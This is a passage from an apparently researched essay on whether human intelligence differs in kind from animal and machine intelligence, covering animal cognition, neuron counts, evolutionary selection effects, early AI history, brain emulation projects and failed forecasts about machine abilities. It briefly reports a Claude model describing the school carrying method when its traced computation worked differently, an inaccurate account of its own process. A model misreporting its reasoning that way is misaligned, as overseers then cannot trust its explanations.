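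Octopuses are much more distant relatives. Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto trained some octopuses to attack a red ball and others to attack a white one, then let untrained octopuses watch them. In 1992 they reported that the watchers mostly chose the ball they had seen attacked. A natural liking for red cannot explain this, since those that had watched attacks on the white ball chose white. But the demonstration may only have drawn their attention to one of the balls, and choosing a ball for that reason would take much less intelligence than understanding what the other octopus was doing.

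### How sharp the difference is

Bownds (2008), in *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds*, reported that most of the commentaries on *Darwin's mistake* opposed it and that several cited dolphins and birds as counterexamples. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggested that animals might do better if they first had the kinds of experience that lead to relational thought in children. He later took part in an experiment that supports this, which Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported in 2015. After long practice at matching cards by colour, shape and number, two hooded crows matched pairs by their relation without being trained to. A critic can still say that the crows were comparing amounts of variety, but they succeeded with only two items in each display, where the baboons had failed.

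An animal may also fail a test because the test does not suit it. Voudouris and colleagues describe how dogs seemed unable to keep track of a hidden object until researchers realised that the dogs were watching the container used to move it. Such failures make it hard to show that any ability is absent in every nonhuman species.

*Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) offers another reason for caution (an autapomorphy is a trait that only one lineage has). It argues that the gap between humans and other animals looks so wide because all our closest relatives are extinct, which would make our uniqueness partly an accident. Neanderthals made complicated tools, controlled fire and survived ice ages, and they died out only about 40,000 years ago. If they were still alive, hardly anyone would say that only our species had general intelligence.

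The gap between humans and other animals may also come partly from human inventions. In *Taking symbols for granted*, Lupyan asks whether it could result from external systems of symbols rather than from a different kind of mind. With written numerals, for example, most people who have been to school can multiply two six-digit numbers, which hardly anyone can do mentally.

Even if Penn and colleagues are right that only humans reason about relations between relations, that would not settle whether other animals have general intelligence. A crow that understands no analogies may still learn to solve many kinds of unfamiliar problems. Apes and crows very probably have some general intelligence if it comes in degrees, but no other living animal comes close to having it if it requires anything like the human range, which includes engineering, law and medicine.

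### The search for a general factor in animals

The statistical factor that psychologists call general intelligence, or *g*, typically accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in people's scores on mental tests. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews attempts to find a similar factor in animals.

The most consistent results came from mice. In a typical study, 40 mice attempted six tasks, including mazes and a puzzle, and one factor accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in their performance. In most mouse studies the figure is between 30 and 40 per cent. Mice that scored highly on this factor were also better at inferring the meaning of a new item by elimination. Their scores did not simply reflect how anxious they were or how well they could see and move.

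The results for great apes conflict. Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave 15 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children and found no general factor common to all the tasks in either group. William Hopkins and colleagues gave 13 similar tasks to 99 chimpanzees and found one. They attributed about half of the variation in this factor to genes, and it remained stable when they retested 86 of the animals two years later. The choice of statistical method can affect the result, and most animal studies are small. Psychologists needed data from thousands of people to come close to agreeing on the structure of human intelligence.

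Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) pooled 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tasks in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals*. The average correlation was 0.185, so scores on one task account for about 3 per cent of the variation in scores on another. They considered this relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals.

This finding conflicts less with the results from mice than it may appear to. If every pair among six tests has a correlation of 0.185, the main factor accounts for 32 per cent of the variation, which is about what the mouse studies found. Even if the six tests were unrelated, the main factor would account for at least 17 per cent, because it always accounts for at least as much of the variation as a single test does. So a factor that accounts for a third of the variation is compatible with fairly weak correlations between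 abilities.

Other critics question whether such a factor measures intelligence at all. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call it "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of wild birds, notes that the factor could arise if all the tasks depended on one mechanism, such as learning by association. Animals that formed associations quickly would then do well on every task, regardless of how well they could reason.

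Using *g* to decide whether humans are unique has a more basic problem. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that the factor describes a population and does not measure how general any individual is. If some of a thousand pocket calculators had weak batteries, those calculators would do badly at every kind of sum. This would produce a strong general factor, even though none of the thousand could do anything except arithmetic. A thousand identical geniuses would have no general factor, because their scores would not vary. Finding *g* in mice therefore does not show that mice have general intelligence in the ordinary sense, and failing to find *g* in chimpanzees would not show that chimpanzees lack general intelligence.

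### Brains

If human intelligence were wholly unlike that of other animals, we might expect the human brain to be built unusually. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a way to estimate the number of neurons in a brain by dissolving its tissue into an even suspension and counting the cell nuclei in samples. In 2009 she and her colleagues reported that the brains of four men had an average of 86 billion neurons, about as many as one would expect in a primate brain of that size. Rodent brains follow a different rule, in which neurons become larger as their number grows. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms.

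By neuron count, the human brain is a large primate brain, which is consistent with a difference of degree between humans and other animals. This does not rule out a difference of kind, because neuron counts do not measure how neurons are connected, and a modest change in those connections might allow a new kind of thinking. The total number of neurons is also a poor guide to intelligence. African elephants have about three times as many as humans, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. Humans have about 16 billion neurons in the cerebral cortex, roughly three times as many as elephants.

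Birds have small, tightly packed neurons. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found that parrots and crows have as many forebrain neurons as some monkeys with much larger brains. Scientists had long assumed that birds' intelligence was limited because they lack a layered cortex like ours.

The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 300 million years ago. Two studies published in *Science* in February 2025 examined how their brains have evolved since. Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues compared chicks, geckos and mice, and found that birds and mammals have similar circuits for processing sights and sounds. The neurons in these circuits form at different times and in different parts of the developing brain, which suggests that the circuits evolved separately. Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues found that chickens share most types of inhibitory neuron (which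 quieten other neurons) with mammals and reptiles, but that many of the chickens' excitatory neurons (which activate others) have diverged.

Similar circuits therefore seem to have evolved in more than one way, although from some of the same starting parts. These studies concern the senses of chickens, and nobody has yet traced the circuits that a crow uses to solve a problem. But the studies count against the idea that advanced processing requires the layout of the mammalian cortex.

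### Why our own case cannot show that intelligence evolves easily

Chalmers's argument from evolution works only if evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce human intelligence. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) explain why evolution's success on the only planet we have examined closely does not rule out such luck.

Suppose a million planets have life, and two theories about them are equally likely. According to the first, intelligence evolves easily, and beings who can ask about its origins appear on 500,000 of the planets. According to the second, intelligence is so difficult to evolve that such beings appear on just one. Someone who picked a planet at random and found intelligent life there would have excellent evidence for the first theory, because that discovery is 500,000 times more likely if the first theory is true.

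Earth is not a random sample, because we can only ask the question from a planet where intelligence evolved. Under either theory, everyone who asks finds that intelligence evolved on their own planet, though under the second only one planet has anyone to ask. Since we would be certain to observe this under either theory, the observation should leave us at the even odds we started with. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

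Animals outside our own line of descent are better evidence of how easily cleverness evolves, because we would be here whether or not they had become clever. Suppose that such clever animals exist on every planet with beings like us if cleverness is easy to evolve, but on only one in a hundred if it is hard. Finding them on Earth is then 100 times more likely if cleverness is easy to evolve. If we started with even odds that it is easy, finding them raises those odds to 100 to 1, or a probability of about 99 per cent.

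Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had only a very simple nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. Crows also make tools, and one named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. She may have been adapting a habit rather than inventing a solution, because biologists later saw wild-caught crows of her species bending twigs into tools. Memory, learning and tool use have therefore evolved more than once from very simple beginnings, so they probably did not need extraordinary luck each time.

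However, Shulman and Bostrom point out that luck could have come earlier, in something all these animals inherited. Nervous systems of this kind may have evolved only once, and for all we know that was extremely unlikely. Luck could also have come later, between the intelligence of a crow and that of a human. A crow's brain might work in a way that evolution could not easily have extended, just as making a chess program better at chess does not turn it into a general problem-solver.

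No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that such intelligence is hard to achieve. The first species to reach it may prevent others from following, by driving them to extinction or taking over the way of life that would have favoured them. High intelligence may also be rare because its benefits seldom outweigh its drawbacks. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of body weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's resting energy. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (Klotz, 2026) observes that horseshoe crabs have survived for over 450 million years without anything like a human brain.

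The timing of evolution also gives some evidence about how many unlikely steps intelligence required. The physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson considered what would happen if there were several, each of which would normally take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. On the rare planets where all the steps happened in time, they would tend to be spread out across that period. On those planets, the chance that the last of *n* steps came before a fraction *f* of the period had passed is *f* to the power *n*. Earth's habitable period seems to be about four-fifths over. The chance of finishing this early is 0.8 to the power 7, or 21 per cent, with seven steps, and about 2 in 10 billion with a hundred.

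So there were probably not many hard steps. By the same reasoning, Shulman and Bostrom infer that probably no more than one occurred in the roughly 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. One would still be enough to produce the kind of difference Penn and colleagues describe. The calculation also depends on a very simple model and an uncertain estimate of how long Earth will remain habitable.

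Some philosophers would reach a more optimistic conclusion without evidence from animals, by using the self-indication assumption. Under this principle, your existence is a reason to favour theories on which more observers like you exist. In the example of a million planets, the theory that intelligence evolves easily becomes 500,000 times more likely than its rival. But the principle has consequences that are hard to accept. For example, anyone who thought there was even a tiny chance that the universe contains infinitely many such observers would have to become certain of it. The evidence from crows and octopuses is a safer basis for an argument because it does not depend on this principle.

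### From animals to machines

Even if evolution could produce intelligence without extraordinary luck, engineers might not be able to. They could repeat evolution on a computer, but Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at about 10^16, and today's fastest runs at about 10^18. A search aimed directly at intelligence would be far more efficient than evolution, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether it would reduce the figure by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25. The builders of today's language models did not repeat evolution, so this estimate is of little use in judging their prospects.

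The case for a difference in kind between humans and animals also does little to support a barrier to machines. Penn and colleagues say that human minds come closer than animal minds to a "physical symbol system", a term that the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used for a machine that stores and manipulates symbols, such as a digital computer. Penn and colleagues also suggest that computer models combining symbols with networks of simple units may help explain the human ability to manipulate symbols. If they are right, humans differ from other animals by having more of an ability that computers already have.

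Voudouris and colleagues describe a more general idea behind the study of animal minds, that cognition can arise in very differently structured systems if their parts are suitably arranged. Crows and octopuses support this, since they solve problems with brains organised very differently from ours, so thinking doesn't require a human or even a mammalian brain. But crows and octopuses are still living animals made of cells, with neurons inherited from a distant common ancestor and bodies they have to keep alive. If general intelligence required any of those things, every animal ever studied would meet that requirement and no present-day computer would.

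## Evidence from attempts to model the mind and copy the brain

One way to find out whether a machine can have human intelligence is to describe that intelligence and try to build it. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten people spend two months on this at Dartmouth College. Their premise, now called the Dartmouth conjecture, was that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described precisely enough "that a machine can be made to simulate it". They expected a well-chosen group to make a significant advance in one summer on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language.

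The conjecture is only that a precise enough description would be sufficient. It leaves open whether anyone will find one and whether a machine could become intelligent without one. The common idea that people must understand the mind to build one combines the claim that understanding human thinking would be enough to build a generally intelligent machine with the claim that nobody can build one without it. Understanding a process is not always enough to reproduce it, since physicists have known for decades that fusion powers the Sun, but no power station runs on it yet. People also brewed beer for thousands of years without knowing that yeast is alive, so understanding is not always necessary.

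Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, accept that people can make fire without knowing any chemistry, but argue that nobody could just happen to build a human-level intelligence. However, they have in mind a machine with a human-like psychology, including motives and the capacity to suffer. That is harder to build than a machine that can learn and solve many kinds of problem.

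Nobody fully understands the mind, so researchers cannot test whether a full understanding would be enough, but they have written programs based on partial theories. In the 1950s Newell and Simon asked people to think aloud while solving logic problems, then wrote the General Problem Solver to work in a similar way. It compared the present situation with the goal, picked a difference and looked for a step that would reduce it. The program solved several kinds of puzzle, but only after someone had worked out how to represent each puzzle and listed the permitted steps. Dietrich and colleagues count it among many failed attempts to reproduce human intelligence. Such failures do not refute the Dartmouth conjecture, because the theories described only a small part of what people do.

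### Turing's unorganized machines

In *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), Turing suggested a way to avoid describing the whole adult mind. He compared an infant's cortex to an "unorganized machine", which begins with little structure and acquires more through training. An engineer would then have to describe only the untrained machine and the method of teaching it.

Turing's simplest version consists of many identical units with random connections. Each unit takes signals from two others. At every tick of a central clock, it is off if both were on at the previous tick, and on otherwise. With the right connections, enough of these units can carry out any logical operation that a computer can. In another version, he added a switch to each connection so that training could turn some connections on and others off.

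He also described a machine that learns from reward and punishment. It has a table of what to do in each situation, but most of the entries are blank. When the machine reaches a blank entry, it picks an action at random and records it tentatively. A "pleasure" signal makes all the tentative entries permanent, and a "pain" signal erases them all.

This can be very slow, because a pain signal erases the good guesses along with the bad ones. If a task requires ten correct choices between two options, and the teacher responds only at the end, the machine will get them all right about once in 1,024 attempts. Turing trained a machine of this type on paper until it could act as a general-purpose computer, but he had to give it an external memory. His report was not published until 1968, so it had little influence on early AI research.

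### What engineers took from brains and animals

A different model of the neuron proved more influential. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a neuron as a unit that fires when the number of active inputs reaches a threshold. A unit with two inputs and a threshold of two fires only if both inputs are active. With a threshold of one, it fires if either is active. Later researchers gave each connection an adjustable strength, which allowed a network to learn.

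Neural networks borrowed little from neuroscience. Dietrich and colleagues point out that when the networks became popular in the 1980s, researchers still used simplified neurons based on a 1943 model and ignored most of what neuroscientists had learned since. The usual training method, backpropagation, works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Dietrich and colleagues see no convincing evidence that brains use backpropagation, though they cite work suggesting that brains might do something similar.

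Networks that recognise images are based more on the study of real brains. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to an edge at a particular angle and place, and others that respond to the same edge across a wider area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with a similar arrangement. One layer detected a small pattern anywhere in the image, and the next responded to the pattern even if it had shifted slightly. The network that succeeded on ImageNet in 2012 was a much larger descendant of this design.

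Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, comes partly from experiments on animals. In the 1890s Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that they could open by pulling a loop or pressing a lever. They escaped faster with practice, and he concluded that animals tend to repeat actions that bring satisfaction. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who had worked on models of animal conditioning, developed a way for programs to learn before the final reward arrives. For example, if a program estimates its chance of winning a game at 60 per cent, and then at 70 per cent a move later, it immediately raises its estimate for the earlier position, whereas Turing's machine would have had to wait for the result at the end.

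This method then helped explain the brain. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that certain neurons in monkeys fire when the animal gets an unexpected sip of juice. Once a light reliably comes on before the juice, the neurons fire in response to the light instead, much as Sutton and Barto's method would predict.

### Progress without a theory of thinking

In 1955 McCarthy and colleagues thought that the limits of computers mattered less than people's inability to write programs that made full use of them. Sutton (2019) came close to the opposite conclusion in *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers keep building their own understanding of a task into their programs, which helps for a while, but that simpler methods using far more computing power eventually do better. The methods that use computing power best are search, in which a program works through many possibilities,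 and learning.

Many researchers in computer chess wanted programs to use human ideas about the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. In speech recognition, programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical ones. Researchers also spent years trying to put human knowledge of Go into programs, and Sutton thinks this effort proved irrelevant or worse. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, started with only the rules of Go and learned by playing against itself. It beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

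Sutton's history understates what people contributed. Deep Blue, Kasparov's opponent, judged positions using thousands of features that its designers had chosen with advice from grandmasters. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks have convolution built in. Fukushima's first layer performed the same operation, and the idea owes a good deal to Hubel and Wiesel's experiments on cats. Sutton advises giving machines methods of discovery rather than what people have discovered, but people may find such methods by studying minds, as he and Barto did. His examples are stronger evidence against building in what experts know about chess or speech than against studying how animals learn.

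Language models are a stronger case of progress without understanding. McCarthy and colleagues speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules, but nobody writes such rules for a language model. The model begins with billions of adjustable numbers set more or less at random. Each time it predicts the next word of a text, the training program changes the numbers slightly to make the correct word more probable. After training on trillions of words, the model can translate, summarise and write computer code. Companies then train it further, using both people's ratings of its answers and problems whose solutions a computer can check.

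Developers often have to find out how a model works after they have built it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its Claude models added 36 and 59. The model used a procedure nobody had designed, in which some components estimated the rough size of the sum while others worked out that the last digit must be 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it instead described the school method of carrying the one.

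The abilities of these models still come from human minds, as skeptics usually reply, because the models learn from records of human thought. It would be hard to do without such records. AlphaGo Zero could learn without human examples because the rules of Go determine who has won, but no rule determines whether someone has given good advice to a friend. However, needing things people have written does not show that the builders needed to understand how people think. Children also learn to talk from adults who could not explain how they do it.

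Learning from records limits how faithfully a machine can copy a particular person. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, imagine a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary did not mention, it would probably make one up, because a diary contains far less information than a brain. A machine could still have general intelligence without a particular person's memories.

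### Maps of small brains

Zanichelli and colleagues would call the diary model a simulation, not an emulation, because it matches a person's output without reproducing what happens inside the person. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* compares brain emulation to software that lets a laptop run old Nintendo games. The software reproduces the logic of the original console's hardware, so the games behave as they did on the console.

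Someone who emulates a brain has to understand how its parts work but not how they produce thought together, much as a person can copy out a poem in a language they cannot read. Emulation requires a connectome (a map of all the connections between neurons) and rules for how each neuron responds to its inputs. It also requires recordings from living brains to set the values in those rules and to check the result.

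The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a map of its nervous system with about 5,000 chemical synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. They spent 15 years cutting worms into very thin slices, photographing the slices with an electron microscope and tracing the neurons through the prints with coloured pens.

Forty years later, nobody has a faithful emulation of the worm. OpenWorm, a project begun in 2011, has produced a virtual worm that can crawl, and a 2024 model called BAAIWorm moves in a realistic zigzag. But Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, acknowledges that no validated working model exists for any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons.

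A wiring map leaves out too much. Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from the map's predictions because neurons also communicate through chemicals released outside the synapses. More recordings would help, but they are hard to make. Schons notes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the best cover about half of the neurons in a worm held still and less than a third in one free to move.

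Researchers have done more with the fruit fly. In October 2024, the FlyWire Consortium published a complete map of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced that Google and its partners had mapped a male's brain and central nervous system, and called the result the largest brain map to date.

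Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the female's map into a working model in 2024. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals, which gradually leak away, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains how much of the model is assumed. The map supplies the connections and the number of contacts in each. A separate program predicted from the images which chemical each synapse uses. Every neuron has the same threshold and timing because nobody can measure these for every neuron.

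When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to a motor neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube. Real flies extend this tube when they taste sugar. The model also predicted which neurons should be active in between. The researchers tested its predictions by activating the same neurons in live flies with light, and only some held. Schons adds that the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain to prevent interference, and that the model could not learn, fly or court a mate.

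Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modeled the fly's visual system by copying its connections from a map, then training the network to detect motion to find the values the map lacked. The network's predictions matched recordings from real flies in dozens of experiments.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, cleaned itself and fed, and its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more limited achievement. Every 15 milliseconds, Shiu's brain model receives signals from a virtual body and sends back simple commands, such as to go forward or turn, through a handful of neurons. Separate programs, already trained to imitate real flies, convert these commands into leg movements. Eon's engineers chose some of the links between brain and body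 by hand, and the system largely lacks learning.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a few rules (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk) could replace the brain model and the video would look much the same. Lifelike behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a successful emulation. A proper test would have to compare what happens inside the model with what happens inside a fly.

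### The distance to a human brain

The largest maps at the level of individual synapses cover a far smaller share of mammals' brains, as these figures from Zanichelli and colleagues and Schons show:

| Species | Neurons | Largest synapse-level map |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 300 | Whole nervous system |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 120,000 neurons |
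| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 16,000 identified cells |

The human sample is about 0.00007 per cent of a brain, and by 2025 researchers had fully checked only 104 of the sample's neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons thinks new methods could map a whole mouse brain for $100 million, or about $1.40 per neuron. At that price, a human brain would cost about $120 billion, but nobody has yet mapped even a mouse brain with these methods.

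Researchers can already run simulations with as many neurons as a human brain, but these are not copies of one. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China ran 86 billion model neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, 120 times slower than a real brain. According to Schons, the team inferred the connections from an MRI scan, which cannot show individual cells, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a more detailed model of the mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons, run on a Japanese supercomputer. Schons thinks the shortage of data about real neurons is a bigger problem than the shortage of computing power.

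Forecasts for brain emulation differ widely. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, scientists estimate that full emulations of a fruit fly and a young zebrafish could take three to eight years, and a human one a few decades. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that many fly neuroscientists had thought even a fly was probably decades away. Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. A new Stanford project aims to build a "digital twin" of the human brain from data scientists will collect over five years, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. The shorter estimates come mainly from people who work on emulation, which is a reason to treat them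 with caution.

The slow progress gives little support to the idea that human intelligence is unique in principle. The obstacle to modelling worms cannot be something that only humans have. Researchers can also name a great deal of missing data, so their failures do not show that a computer could not do what neurons do, but nobody has yet shown that it can. If researchers had all of these data for a worm and their model still failed, that would be a better reason to doubt that a computer can reproduce a nervous system, as the emulation argument requires.

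### Predicting what people choose

Psychologists have also tried to model human behaviour without modelling the brain. In July 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described in *Nature* a program called Centaur, which predicts what people will do in psychological experiments. They converted data from 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices, into ordinary text. They then added a small set of parameters to a 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta and trained the new parameters to predict the choices.

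In one common type of experiment, a person repeatedly chooses between two slot machines without knowing which pays better. Centaur receives the instructions and a record of the person's earlier choices and winnings, and gives a probability for each possible next choice.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose data they had left out of its training. In almost every experiment, it predicted their choices better than models that psychologists had designed for each task. On average, it assigned a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person made, compared with about 57 per cent for the specialised models. Centaur also predicted well when the experimenters changed the story around a task, used three slot machines instead of two, or asked logical reasoning questions of a kind absent from the training data.

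Critics object that predicting choices does not explain them. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave Centaur a memory test in which people typically recall about seven digits, and it recalled 256. A good theory of human memory would explain why people remember so few. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to always choose a particular letter. A person would obey, but in some of the tasks Centaur still favoured the choices that people had made under the original instructions. This suggests that it relied on patterns in the data rather than an understanding of the task.

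A year earlier, Dietrich and colleagues had made a similar point about neural networks in general, writing that "Emulation is not explanation". But accurate predictions can help people find explanations. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and a simpler model got wrong, and used them to improve the simpler model. The improved model predicted about as well as Centaur and, unlike Centaur, was one people could understand.

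The criticisms matter more for psychology than for machine intelligence. A program that recalls 256 digits is a poor model of human memory, but its better memory does not make it less intelligent. Perfect predictions would not make Centaur generally intelligent either, because predicting which slot machine someone will choose is only one kind of task.

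## The record of machines on abilities once reserved for humans

Some people have named a specific task that they said no machine would ever do, or could do without full human intelligence. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence and might prefer to talk about poetry. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes this forecast and calls it "thoroughly disproved". The table below lists other such claims. The last is from ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles and admits in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it guessed wrong.

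| Ability | Claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | Ada Lovelace, 1843: Charles Babbage's planned computer had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" | Babbage never finished it, but in 1996 a program proved a conjecture that had defeated mathematicians for about 60 years |
| Translation | Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, philosopher, 1960: "no existing or imaginable program" could tell that "pen" means a playpen in a story about a boy who finds his toy box in one | Language models routinely get such words right |
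| Chess | Hofstadter, 1979: only a program with general intelligence could beat anyone | Deep Blue, which could do nothing but play chess, beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Chess | Garry Kasparov, world champion, 1989: "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" | He was the champion who lost to Deep Blue |
| Go | Piet Hut, astrophysicist, 1997: "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go" | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016 |
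| Conversation | Mitch Kapor, software entrepreneur, 2002: no machine will pass a demanding Turing test by 2029 | Undecided, though GPT-4.5 passed a much easier version in 2025 |
| Research mathematics | Terence Tao, mathematician, 2024: a new set of test problems would "resist AIs for several years at least" | By September 2026 AI systems had solved every problem in a harder tier added later |
| Unfamiliar puzzles | ARC Prize, before March 2026: machines might go on needing more moves than people | In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra needed fewer than the median person on 96 per cent of levels |

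Not all of these people said "never". Lovelace was describing one machine, and Hut and Tao gave only rough dates. The table also makes sceptics look less reliable than they are, because people rarely quote a sceptical forecast that came true.

Bar-Hillel argued that a translation program would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary to know that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a fountain pen, and he thought it absurd to expect a program to have one. He was right that translation takes a great deal of general knowledge, but he did not foresee that a program could learn much of it by training on a vast amount of human writing.

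### Chess and Go

Hofstadter assumed that playing chess better than anyone requires general intelligence, and Deep Blue showed that it doesn't. Davis, writing after Kasparov beat the program in their first match in 1996 and before he lost the second, pointed out that Deep Blue could only produce very good moves. It could not answer even simple questions about chess, such as whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one (it won't).

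Hofstadter's later verdict on Deep Blue was "so what?", according to Longreads. He had always wanted programs that would explain how people think, so his reaction was not necessarily an example of the AI effect, the tendency to stop calling an ability intelligent once a machine has it.

Davis thought Kasparov won in 1996 because he could step back from the game, see where the program was weak and exploit it. Years after AlphaGo's victory, people also found and exploited a weakness in a Go program. By 2022 KataGo played better than any person, but researchers who trained a second program to look for its weaknesses found that KataGo often failed to notice when an opponent was surrounding a large ring of its stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned to use this weakness and in 2023 won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. Good human players see this threat easily. A machine can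 therefore be better than every human at a game and still lack some understanding of it that ordinary players have.

### Conversation

Turing predicted in 1950 that within about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. No program met this standard by 2000. In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had fooled a third of the judges. Some later tests of language models used a simpler version of Turing's game, in which the judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 passed for human in 49.7 per cent of games and real people in 66 per cent. In a more controlled experiment, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in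 a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), the figures were 54 and 67 per cent.

In Turing's own version, the judge questions a person and a machine together and has to choose between them. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this version with 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online. The judge exchanged text messages with both partners on a split screen for up to five minutes. Over 1,023 games, the judges chose as follows:

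| Program | Share of games in which the judge took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, told to play a character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without the character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without the character | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without a character | 21% |

GPT-4.5 was told to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With those instructions, judges took it for the human more often than they did the real humans. The judges were not just guessing, since they did better than chance at telling ELIZA from a human. Even without the character, GPT-4.5 fooled more than 30 per cent of judges overall, the share Turing's forecast required, though it fell slightly short among the students.

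The judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. A typical game had only eight messages, and the judges mostly explained their verdicts by the partner's style. The judges who did best said something bizarre to see how the partner would react, or tried to make it ignore its instructions. These results are good evidence that a machine can pass for a person in a short, casual chat, but weak evidence about general intelligence. Kapor's bet is over a harder test, in which judges interview each candidate for two hours.

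### Mathematics

Until recently, people expected mathematics to be one of the last fields AI would transform, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. In 2021 OpenAI's researchers were delighted when a model scored 55 per cent on a set of school problems. Children aged nine to twelve scored 60 per cent on the same test.

Tao's forecast was about FrontierMath, a test run by the research institute Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, came out in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes it as 50 research-level problems, written by professional mathematicians, that can take experts weeks to solve. Two are public, and Epoch scores models on the other 48. The record later that year was six problems, or 13 per cent.

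Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 38 per cent for a newer OpenAI model. It also discloses that OpenAI paid for the test and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions. The model solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55 per cent of those it did not, the opposite of what would be expected if the model had seen the answers.

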